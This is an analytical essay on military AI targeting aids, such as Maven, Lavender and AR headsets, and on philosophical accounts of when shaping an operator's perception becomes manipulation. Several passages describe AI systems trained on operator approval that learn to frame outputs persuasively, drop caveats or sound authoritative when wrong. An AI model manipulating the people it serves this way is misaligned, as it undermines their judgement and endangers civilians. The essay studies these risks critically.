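# Military AI that shapes what its operators perceive, and the ethics of using it in war

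## How AI came to stand between the operator and the target

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, label and rank the people and things they might attack. Most of the systems that armies discuss in public still require a person to approve the attack. That person is the operator, a term that covers anyone who uses the software's output in a decision to use force, whether a soldier, gunner, analyst or commander. Very often the operator never sees the target directly. They see a box around a truck in a drone video, a name near the top of a list, or a paragraph that summarizes a week of intercepted phone calls, and software now produces all of these.

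AI systems that stand between an operator and a target affect what the operator notices, sees or believes about a situation, whether or not anyone meant them to. This can be good, as when a label draws a tired analyst's attention to an ambulance. The ethical worry is that it can also lead a conscientious person to accept a killing they would have questioned if the same facts had been presented differently.

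Weapons that choose and attack targets without a person raise related problems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, argues that the problems with weapons of limited autonomy mostly concern reliability, whereas software that advises people can also tempt them to hand over the decision about who lives or dies.

### One attack, from sensor to strike

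The "kill chain" is soldiers' name for the sequence from spotting a target to checking the damage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), units nominate targets for planned attacks, the staff combines the nominations into one prioritised list, and a commander or a delegate approves it. Combining the two gives seven steps: detect, identify, nominate, rank, approve, fire and assess.

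Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* takes a fictional attack through most of these steps. Airwars records civilian casualties and is critical of the technology, but its story is useful because it shows, screen by screen, what information the analyst has. An army is watching a town across the border. In the detection step, software compares satellite images and flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A phone then enters the area and sends a text message. The machine translation contains the words "launching soon", but the analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. The system matches the phone's SIM card to a thirty-year-old man named Christo. A scoring program that uses call records, social media and camera footage rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, the score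 at which the system classifies a person as a member. Identification and nomination happen in a single step, and the analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the result.

The score is based on six calls to enemy personnel in two weeks, three trips near a base, and the fact that about 30% of his Facebook connections are in the opposing army. The same substantial-looking evidence might fit a shopkeeper or a cousin. The analyst reads only part of it before confirming. The system writes an intelligence report for the unit's command, which approves it and sends a surveillance drone. Software analyzing the drone's feed then classifies four figures as military-aged males from their size and gait, and labels the things they are loading as boxes or crates. The analyst urgently recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

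The analyst in this story is not evidence of how real analysts behave, but the tools are real, and they extend to steps the story passes over quickly. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can use the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. The software also identifies the unit best placed to strike and suggests munitions, and after the strike it can review damage reports and produce a new list. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, includes estimating collateral damage among the tasks that AI tools in Maven perform or assist. Software may therefore produce the estimate of civilian deaths that a commander has to weigh against the value of the attack. If related tools are then used to assess what the strike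 hit, there are fewer chances to discover an initial mistake.

Under the American manual, planners receive a target with the nominating unit's "analytical reasoning", an explanation of how striking it would produce the effect the commander wants. Christo's seven comes with a list of contributing items but no argument, so an operator who wants to object must first work out the missing argument, in this case within three minutes.

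### Three kinds of system

Wood and colleagues complain that people discuss "military AI" as if it were one thing, when a fault in one system often has no equivalent in another. Three kinds of system matter for what the operator perceives.

Overlays are labels, boxes or images that software adds to what a person sees on a screen or through a headset. The kind of object recognition that produces them is already used at scale. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that the Vezha module of its DELTA combat system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time. The ministry gives no rate of false alarms, which could endanger civilians. An overlay directs the operator's attention to the boxed area and labels what is inside it.

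Target recommendation systems propose people or objects for attack, a step that soldiers call target nomination. One of the most widely reported is Israel's Lavender, which gives each person a risk score based on phone metadata, social media links and changes of address. The operator sees the system's conclusion first, then examines the basis for it if there is time. Wood and colleagues point out that software that only processes intelligence can make the same mistakes, though fewer steps separate a mistaken nomination from an attack.

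Language models write summaries, translate, and answer typed questions about intelligence. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes how one of them, Anthropic's Claude, is used to put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. When a fluent summary leaves something out, the reader sees no gap.

### From decision trees to Maven

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. This software sorts data and offers information or recommendations that a human may accept or reject. According to Wood and colleagues, the early systems relied on intricate decision trees that specialists built by hand. An officer who doubted the output could in principle trace it back through the tree. Machine learning replaced many of those hand-written rules with patterns drawn from large amounts of data, which made the systems more capable but much harder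 to question.

Armies wanted AI to speed up targeting and handle the volume of sensor data. In the CNA commentary *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella write that in the Second World War it could take weeks or months to turn an aerial photograph into a finished target file. In 1991 Iraqi crews could drive a missile launcher miles away by the time American radar had located it. From 2002 armed drones dealt with that problem by carrying the camera and the missile on one aircraft, but they collected so much data that by 2010 the US Air Force feared it was "swimming in sensors and drowning in data".

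The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to cope with its drone video. Maven's programs used computer vision, the automatic recognition of objects in images, to sort the footage and pick out possible militant hideouts. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that American forces introduced Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia as early as December 2017.

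In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. By his account, they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was in it.

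Palantir's Maven Smart System now shows commanders on one display what they used to look up in eight or nine systems. Klare dates the addition of Claude to late 2024, while the Indian broadcaster NDTV puts the announcement in November 2025. By either account, Maven included Claude when the American war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defence officials say they used Maven in that war to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in four days. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Maven's use is still spreading, and an agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, whose members now also file their situation reports through a Maven application.

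Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) disputes much of the commentary that treats Claude as the main source of the targets in Iran. It says that Claude is one component of Maven, and that Maven itself is not best understood as an "AI targeting system". RUSI also stresses that no algorithm simply takes in raw data and returns a finished, approved target, though it finds the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. The correction is fair but less reassuring than it seems, because if a dozen tools each supply part of the picture, the operator can be wrong in a dozen places and has no single output to distrust.

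### What the law requires of the person who approves

The rules that govern the approval are older than the software. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, sets them out from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Quéguiner thinks the duty to verify codified law that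 already existed.

The standard is diligence. An attacker in doubt must obtain more information before striking. Bombing on mere suspicion is a violation, but an honest mistake after proper checks is not. Twenty years ago, Quéguiner considered it normal for operators never to see the target, since most people who decide on attacks rely on indirect information from intelligence or reconnaissance. They do not need personal knowledge of the target, but they are responsible for wrong decisions they make through incompetence, negligence or bad faith, and the intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information. Software complicates this division of responsibility because it supplies information but cannot be held responsible. Haste is also an old problem. Quéguiner cites Human Rights Watch on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where estimates of civilian harm usually worked well for planned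 targets but poorly for those that appeared suddenly.

The decision to strike also depends on more than the law. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify how much of it a machine may perform. The demand for meaningful human control goes further, since it would require a human to have enough information, time and power to decide on an attack, not merely approve it. The term has no settled definition. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) calls for binding rules that require such control over autonomous weapons, with clear human responsibility for every targeting decision. According to RUSI, several Western militaries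 prefer to speak of "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, which gives them more discretion. Christo's analyst had the power to say no throughout, but lacked time and, arguably, information.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, an analyst might confirm a man as a fighter because the software gave him a high score, even though the file on her screen lists him as a paramedic. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A drone crew might not report children entering a courtyard because the software has not marked them.

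Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is reliable enough to use. This distrust can endanger civilians, for example if a commander ignores a correct software warning that a building holds twelve civilians because the software counted sheep as people last month.

Writers on the subject use "automation bias" loosely. Klare, for instance, applies the term to any increased reliance on AI targeting. But relying heavily on a very reliable tool is not a bias, and to show that an operator is biased, one has to know how often the system is right, which outsiders rarely know for military systems. Wood and colleagues raise another problem, which does not depend on the error rate. Because of framing effects, the way a system presents a recommendation can incline people to accept it even when the decision is formally entirely theirs.

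### What optimists and pessimists expect

Optimists expect AI to spare civilians. Attacks on military targets kill civilians when the attacker mistakes them for something else or when they are close by, and optimists argue that more information helps in both cases. They expect a commander with the video, the intercepts and a harm estimate on one screen to make fewer mistakes than one who has to consult eight systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, says the tools help leaders "cut through the noise", although he emphasizes deciding faster than the enemy can react. Commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* insist that AI supports the targeting process and does not control it.

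Pessimists expect restraint to weaken. Hehir writes that the companies promise precision but deliver "killing at scale". In Hehir's account, reviewers approve strikes within seconds, and a thousand strikes in a day can together kill thousands of civilians even if each strike is lawful. Jones and Kinsella, in the CNA commentary, fear that AI could make it easier to go to war while people end up rubber-stamping its work. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

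Early evidence gives little support to the hope that military AI will reduce civilian harm. Shabibi finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the military has not disclosed how many strikes Maven's algorithms aided.

Summers argues that AI brings a more basic change, because earlier technologies mostly affected the input to a human decision, while AI "reaches the verdict itself". This is not quite right for decision-support systems, where the verdict formally stays with a person. But the input now has the form of a verdict (this man is a fighter, strike this building first), and the person reviews it largely with material that the same system has selected, translated or labelled. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, published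 Australian doctrine does not yet set out the standard for a commander who authorises a strike on an AI-written recommendation. Any such standard will depend on how much a human's approval is worth if the system has shaped what that human perceives.

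## When shaping perception becomes manipulation

Many things can change an operator's view of a target without undermining her approval. Perception shaping is any effect of a system on what its operator notices, sees or believes about a situation, whether or not anyone intended it. A thermal camera shapes perception, and so does dirt on its lens. Manipulation is a more serious charge, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about what counts as manipulation, mostly with lovers, advertisers and doctors in mind. Klenk argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that the choice of definition has practical consequences. Engineers who define manipulation as hidden influence will look at quite different features of a product from engineers who define it as a kind of social pressure, and they will probably build different products.

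### A man in a farmyard

An analyst watching a farmyard through a drone's camera might have to decide whether the man there is holding a rifle, when he is actually holding a spade.

If the software labels the spade a rifle because the picture is poor, and shows how uncertain the label is, it has made an honest error. The analyst may end up with a false belief, but nothing has exploited a weakness in her judgement. Bias is error that leans in one direction. If the developers trained the software on thousands of rifles and very few farm tools, it will mistake spades for rifles far more often than the reverse. The analyst can be biased too, and automation bias may lead her to accept the label even though she can see the man digging.

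A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define it, predictably changes people's behaviour through the setting in which they choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, a map that opens with schools and clinics already marked nudges the analyst towards caution, but she can switch the marks off.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish persuasion, coercion and deception by what each does to a person's ability to decide. Persuasion, in their narrow sense, offers reasons or incentives openly and leaves the person to weigh them. The software persuades the analyst if it shows her two frames in which the object looks like a barrel and one in which the man digs with it. Coercion leaves the person only one acceptable option. A commander coerces the analyst if he threatens her with prison unless she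 confirms the rifle, but her judgement is intact, because a threat works only on someone who understands it. Deception causes a false belief, as when a colleague passes off last week's footage of a gunman as the live picture.

Now suppose that, just before the analyst answers, the screen replays genuine footage of an ambush that killed two of her friends. She remains free to answer "spade". But the ambush has no bearing on what this man is holding, and if someone arranged the replay to get her to say yes, most people would call it manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a civilian example that also contains no falsehood, in which someone keeps a traveller off a plane by telling her about real, recent crashes. Like Susser and colleagues, they therefore treat deception as one of several forms of manipulation.

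Defining manipulation as all influence between persuasion and coercion is too broad. Klenk gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which is neither persuasion nor coercion but is hardly manipulation. A definition also needs to describe how the influence works.

### Influence that the operator does not notice

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person is not aware of or that defeats the ordinary assumptions that would have let her become aware of it. They are concerned with who makes the decision. An analyst who knows that her commander wants a yes can weigh his wish as one more fact, and the decision remains hers, but she cannot weigh an influence she does not know about. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that manipulators target and exploit vulnerabilities in how people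 decide, but in *Online Manipulation* hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition.

Sunstein doubts that anyone can specify what has to be hidden for an influence to count as manipulation. He asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it is enough for smokers to guess roughly why the pictures are there. Smokers would have a complaint if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to turn them into drinkers. By the same reasoning, an analyst does not need to know the psychology of colour to understand a red box, but she would have a complaint if the boxes turned red whenever her unit fell behind its quota of strikes.

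That answers Sunstein's example, but Klenk asks what software must hide to count as manipulative, which is harder to answer. It might be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the content was produced. If hiding how the content was produced is enough, any AI-written intelligence summary not labeled as such is manipulative, however accurate it is.

Another objection is that some manipulation is open. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Some philosophers reply that it is the manipulator's intention that must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either. Susser and colleagues deny that open pressure is manipulation. They argue that someone who cannot resist it has been coerced, and someone who could have resisted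 has simply acted on bad reasons. But neither description fits a gunner who gives in to the fifth reminder in a minute. She had acceptable alternatives, so by their own definition she wasn't coerced, and she gave in because the reminders wore her down, not because they gave her a new reason.

### Faulty beliefs, attention and emotions

Noggle's own account, from 1996, is based on standards for mental states. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is most relevant to the choice. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. The standard for attention makes the account useful for military displays, because an overlay whose labels are all accurate can still fix the operator's attention on the wrong thing.

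Those who define manipulation as inducing a faulty mental state disagree about whose standards determine what is faulty. In 1996, Noggle held that the manipulator must aim to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty. Others use an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill adds that the fault must typically be against the manipulated person's own interest. Her addition fits advertising much better than war, where an analyst who wrongly confirms that a man's spade is a rifle may lose nothing because the harm falls on the man.

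Susser and colleagues argue that the account counts some open influence as manipulation and misses some that is hidden. Suppose a woman loves martinis but should not drink, and her friends openly parade them in front of her. They are trying to give her a desire she has no good reason to have, but she knows what they are doing and makes her own choice. Suppose instead that her friends want her to stay sober, and secretly arrange for her to come across articles on the calories in alcohol. Her decision improves, but in their view she has been manipulated. Similarly, a commander who wants his crews to take more care might secretly have photographs of the village's children put into their briefing slides. This is manipulation if the test is whether the influence is hidden, but not if the test is whether he tried to make their judgement worse.

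Noggle's encyclopedia entry criticizes his own early view of manipulation, because charm, nagging and emotional blackmail need not create any faulty belief or emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that manipulation induces mistakes, and that giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement is also a mistake. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way remains open.

### Influence that bypasses reason

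The oldest intuition about manipulation is that it bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and the popular (and probably false) picture of subliminal advertising, in which a flashed message makes people buy a drink without thinking. It excludes almost everything people ordinarily call manipulation. It also excludes most of what happens in a targeting cell, where an analyst who confirms a target has usually thought about it, if only for a few seconds. But if "bypassing" includes every non-rational influence, the account covers far too much. Graphic warnings about texting while driving would be manipulative, and so would asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what she is about to do, an appeal an army can hardly do without if it wants its soldiers to show restraint.

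On newer accounts, manipulation interferes with reasoning instead of bypassing it. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Massimo Renzo, the manipulator uses a person's ability to act on reasons to make her fall short of them. These accounts better fit an operator who reasons carefully from what the screen shows her. Their difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "reasons" can mean several things, including the reasons a person really has and the reasons she believes she has. In the second sense, the analyst who believes the rifle is there has a reason to report it.

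Other philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, though most of them accept that manipulation takes other forms too. The standard example, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is a patient who takes a drug because he does not want to upset his doctor. He is not convinced by the drug and could refuse it, but the doctor's authority makes refusing awkward, a kind of pressure familiar to soldiers.

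### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with aims. Software may have none, or none in the sense that people do.

Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional. They argue that people already know that causes outside their awareness affect them, and that accidental influence does not make anyone feel like a puppet, but that people do not expect someone to meddle deliberately with their decisions. Noggle's account, which Werner (2024) singles out in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* as the most significant of those that start from the influencer, also requires the influence to be intentional. Carroll and colleagues add an argument about machines. Defining manipulation as any covert and harmful behaviour that a system's training would reward, without mentioning intent, seems too loose. Under that definition,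 a system that tries a harmful trick once while exploring options at random has manipulated someone, even though it did so by accident and shows no pattern of doing so.

However, manipulation may not require intention, even in people. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get his way and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which looks like manipulation although Joan never consciously intends it. The encyclopedia entry considers an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. The algorithm may well select features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that such an algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like".

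Carroll and colleagues try to define intent in a way that could apply to software. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning for how the behaviour affects some objective. Ashton, one of the co-authors, has a stricter test for whether a system intends a result. The system must have had an alternative action, be able to observe whether the result occurs, foresee that its action causes the result, and benefit from it. There is no agreed way to measure any of this in a large model whose representation of the world is implicit in its parameters.

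Incentives are easier to examine. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. One can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's action to its reward that passes through a person's mind. Suppose a label makes the analyst more confident, her confidence leads to a confirmation, and the confirmation counts as success in training. The system then has an incentive to make her confident, whether or not the label is right. An incentive does not prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to exploit it. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text. But an army can use incentives to decide where to look for manipulation before anything has gone wrong.

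Klenk's "indifference" account falls between accounts based on intent and those based on incentive. In his view, manipulating someone means influencing her by a method chosen without regard to whether it reveals reasons to her. The definition fits products whose features are kept because they work. *Rethinking Manipulation* sets out the account and points out that a website's design can serve a function that no person or group intended. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk goes further, arguing that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice, and that an injustice can occur without anyone intending it.

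Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by its effects. An AI-generated statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which roughly means having the available relevant information and enough time to think. Christo's analyst, in the story Airwars tells, lacked both. But the definition also covers honest mistakes. If the software calls the spade a rifle while a clearer frame is stored but unseen, it has led the analyst away from the choice she would have endorsed. Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI-generated content than people normally apply to each other. This is sensible as a standard of quality, but too broad to support an accusation of manipulation.

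Recent work still defines manipulation in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) keeps the intent condition and defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, which is close to the hidden-influence view. The European Union's AI Act prohibits techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes to read that word through a functional notion of intent like the one in Carroll and colleagues, so that a systematic pattern could count as purposeful without proof that a machine has a human mind. It also warns against using covertness as the test, although covert influence is on average more manipulative.

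A strict intent requirement depends on evidence that will rarely exist for targeting software. Investigators can find out what the developers rewarded, what the army measured, and how operators behaved before and after a change to the display, but they are much less likely to find a message proposing to deceive the analysts.

### Where the influence comes from

Designers choose the colours, the defaults and the score at which a word such as "match" appears. They may do so to inform the operator or to make the product look decisive in a demonstration. Perhaps more often, they do not consider how these choices affect the operator's judgement. One option in the encyclopedia entry is to call a system manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulation, even if nobody intended any.

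The commanding institution can turn a harmless product into a manipulative one without changing the code, for example by shortening the time limit or switching off a layer of the map. It also has authority over the operator that no vendor has, so an analyst may feel a stronger form of the pressure on Faden's patient when a colonel has set the time limit. The institution may have good reasons for all of this, since haste is sometimes necessary in war.

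The intent to manipulate is clearest when an enemy breaks into the system or feeds it false data. The enemy is then using the software as a tool, and the designers may be at fault only for leaving it open to attack.

A system trained on operators' approval can also be a source of manipulation, and it is the hardest source to fit into the older philosophy. Many language models are trained partly by rewarding answers people approve of. Carroll and colleagues warn that, without constraints, this gives a model an incentive to win approval by any available means. They mention that such models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because authoritative language fooled the people who rated the answers.

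Developers might retrain a targeting tool each month using records of which nominations analysts confirmed. If analysts confirm more often when shown a tightly cropped picture and a flat statement than when shown a wide picture with two caveats, the retraining will favour the cropped picture and flat statement. After a year, analysts would see less of what might have made them refuse, even though nobody lied or decided to remove the caveats. This does not require sophisticated training. Carroll and colleagues say that the ordinary cycle of retraining and adjustment in recommender systems can have a similar effect if a company keeps whatever raises its profits.

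*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, argues that developers who optimise a system for acceptance or adoption are optimising for the outcomes through which manipulation works, so their own metrics will not reveal the problem. An army that judged a tool by how often analysts accept its target nominations would mistake increasing manipulation for an improvement in the tool. Extending this argument from robots and recommendations to targeting is an inference, and it depends on whether anyone trains or evaluates targeting software in this way.

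*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that if manipulation does not require intent, we can call the algorithm itself the manipulator and stop looking for guilt in particular engineers. That may help to find the problem, but it would be a bad way to assign responsibility, since somebody chose approval as the measure of success. Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having "intent" does not excuse its designers.

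### Five displays on which the accounts disagree

Whether a display manipulates its operator can depend on how manipulation is defined, as five imaginary examples show. In the first, the software draws a red box around a rifle that a man really is holding. In the second, it finds a 51% probability that a face belongs to a wanted man but shows only the word "match". The third display gives the analyst ninety seconds to decide about a truck that will be parked for an hour. The fourth has a mode that hides everyone the software has not classified as armed, including the children in the yard. In the fifth, an enemy has altered the overlay so that it labels an aid lorry "rocket launcher".

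| Account | Correct red box | 51% shown as "match" | Short countdown | Civilians left out | Enemy's overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | If someone meant to hide the score | If someone meant her to think the truck was leaving | If someone meant to hide them | Yes |
| Faulty beliefs, attention or emotions | No | If someone meant to overstate the match | If someone meant to create false urgency | If someone meant her to think the yard was clear | Yes |
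| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes, if deliberate | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons | No | If nobody cared what the word conveyed | If nobody cared whether there was a reason to hurry | If nobody cared what she needed to see | Yes |
| Effects on the choice | No | If the score would have changed her decision | If more time would have changed it | If seeing them would have changed it | If the true label would have changed it |

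The red box is not manipulative under any of the accounts, but only because the example is so simple. In a district where shepherds carry rifles, a man with a rifle may not be a fighter, and a display that boxes the rifle but not his sheep could direct the operator's attention to the less relevant fact. A designer who intended that result would be manipulating the operator by Noggle's 1996 standard, even though the label is correct.

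The word "match" is true if the developers set the threshold at 50%, so whether it misleads depends on what people reasonably assume when they read it. Under both the hidden-influence account and Noggle's, a designer who dropped the number to save space did not manipulate analysts, but one who dropped it because they hesitated at 51% did, even though the screen is identical. Under Klenk's account, a designer who never asked what the word would suggest to analysts would also be manipulating them. That seems right, because asking was part of the designer's job.

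Philosophers disagree most sharply about the countdown. If the analyst thinks the clock shows when the truck will leave, she has a false belief about the target, and whether she was manipulated depends only on whether someone meant her to have it. If she knows that headquarters sets ninety seconds for everything, nothing about the clock is hidden, so on the view of Susser and colleagues it cannot manipulate her. But it can still make her decide worse than she would have with ten minutes, and philosophers who count pressure as manipulation have this sort of case in mind.

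Taken literally, the claim that manipulation bypasses reason has some force only when the system leaves civilians out of the display, because the analyst cannot deliberate about children who never appear. An analyst who remembers switching the mode on herself knows that the picture is incomplete, but a colleague who inherits the setting on the next shift may not. The designer may only have wanted a tidier screen. If so, he did not manipulate her under accounts that require an intention to mislead, but under an account based on effects, all that matters is whether she would have refused had she seen the yard.

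Two of the accounts do not count the enemy's overlay as manipulation. The pressure account excludes it because nobody is pressing the analyst, but most philosophers who hold that view accept that manipulation takes other forms too. The account on which manipulation literally bypasses reason cannot be defended in that way. It excludes the overlay because the analyst reasons properly from the false label, yet few people would deny that the enemy has manipulated her. The classifier could have put the same false label on the lorry by mistake. The analyst cannot tell which has happened, so any safeguard has to work against both. The difference matters afterwards, when people ask who is to blame.

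### A working definition

From here on, manipulation means influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting its weaknesses, not by giving reasons. It need not be hidden or involve a falsehood. It must be more than an accident, meaning that either someone intended it, someone responsible for the system disregarded how it worked, or the system's training rewarded it. By this definition, the enemy's overlay is manipulation and the correct red box is not. The other three displays are manipulative if someone adopted them to get more approvals, or without caring how they would affect the analyst's judgement.

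Strictly speaking, a display has manipulated someone only if it affected her decision. Susser and colleagues note that this can be very hard to establish, so they prefer to ask about manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Armies could apply that test before putting a system into service, without having to reconstruct what an analyst was thinking before a strike.

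Few philosophers believe that manipulation is always wrong, so defining it does not settle whether an army may ever use it. Parts of the definition are also disputable. Susser and colleagues would reject its treatment of the openly displayed countdown, and anyone who thinks manipulation requires intent would reject the clause about training. Even people who accept the definition could disagree about what counts as a weakness. Every summary takes advantage of the fact that people cannot read everything, and there is no agreed point at which relieving an analyst's limited attention becomes exploiting it. Carroll and colleagues think that distinguishing good influence from harmful influence will always involve contested values. They wrote mainly about how influence affects the person being influenced, but most of the harm from a targeting display falls on people who never see the screen.

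## Displays and headsets that change what soldiers see

An augmented-reality headset lays digital images over a soldier's live view of the world, so he sees the software's label and the person it marks in the same glance. He may have two seconds to decide whether to shoot. An analyst at a monitor, by contrast, knows that everything on the screen came through a machine, and she can look away from it.

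### From camera image to label

Makers of military headsets publish little about how their software recognises objects. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes the defence company Anduril, which says its Lattice software can "detect, track, and classify every object of interest in an operator's vicinity". Object-recognition systems of this kind generally turn a camera image into an overlay in five steps: detection, classification, a threshold, a label and placement.

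During detection, the software searches each camera frame for regions that probably contain something worth examining. In the earlier example of the man digging in a farmyard, it may find the man and a tractor but miss a child crouching behind a trough, because the camera captures only a strip of her sleeve. The later steps process only what detection has found, so nothing on the display indicates that the software missed anyone.

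Classification compares each region with a library, the fixed list of categories that the developers trained the software to recognise. In a common design, the software gives each category a score, and the scores must add up to one. If the library contains rifles, rocket launchers and radios but no spades, the software has to divide the score for a spade among the categories it has, and it may give most of it to "rifle". A missing category therefore often produces a confident false label rather than a blank. The same problem can affect people, because a library that contains only "combatant" and "civilian" has no category for a fighter who is trying to surrender. Developers can add an "unknown" category, but it helps only if they foresaw roughly what sort of unfamiliar thing would turn up.

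The threshold is the minimum score at which the software shows a result. Suppose the spade scores 0.62 as a rifle, while a real rifle, half hidden by a coat, scores 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the software marks both objects as rifles; at 0.6 it marks only the spade, and at 0.7 it marks neither. No threshold gets both right, so whoever sets it has to choose which kinds of mistake to accept.

The software then turns the score into a label, usually a word or a coloured box, so the soldier no longer sees how close the score was to the cutoff. If the label is "hostile" rather than "rifle", it also expresses a conclusion about the person, which a picture of a rifle supports only if someone has already decided that people with rifles in that area are enemies.

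Headsets place labels in the wearer's view by using sensors and user tracking to line up virtual and real images, according to *Augmented Reality Battlefield* (2022), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. An error of one degree in the direction of the head moves a label by about 3.5 metres at a distance of 200 metres, which is enough to put it on someone standing nearby. Labels can also be out of date. If a drone marked a gunman at a doorway a minute ago, the mark may still be there when a neighbour steps out.

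If a soldier has two seconds to look at a crowd of thirty and an overlay marks four armed men, he has a reason to spend that time on those four, even if every label is right. The software may have classified the other twenty-six as unarmed, scored them just below the threshold for marking, or never detected them, and he cannot tell which. An Australian experiment with labels has tested how far people follow such marks.

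### What the US Army has, and what companies promise

The US Army has spent years trying to equip ordinary infantry with such a display. In November 2018 it signed an agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion over ten years, for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset based on the company's HoloLens. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's testing office, lists the headset's intended functions: a see-through display with thermal and low-light images, a compass and shared mapping software, and a link to show the view from the weapon's sight in the headset.

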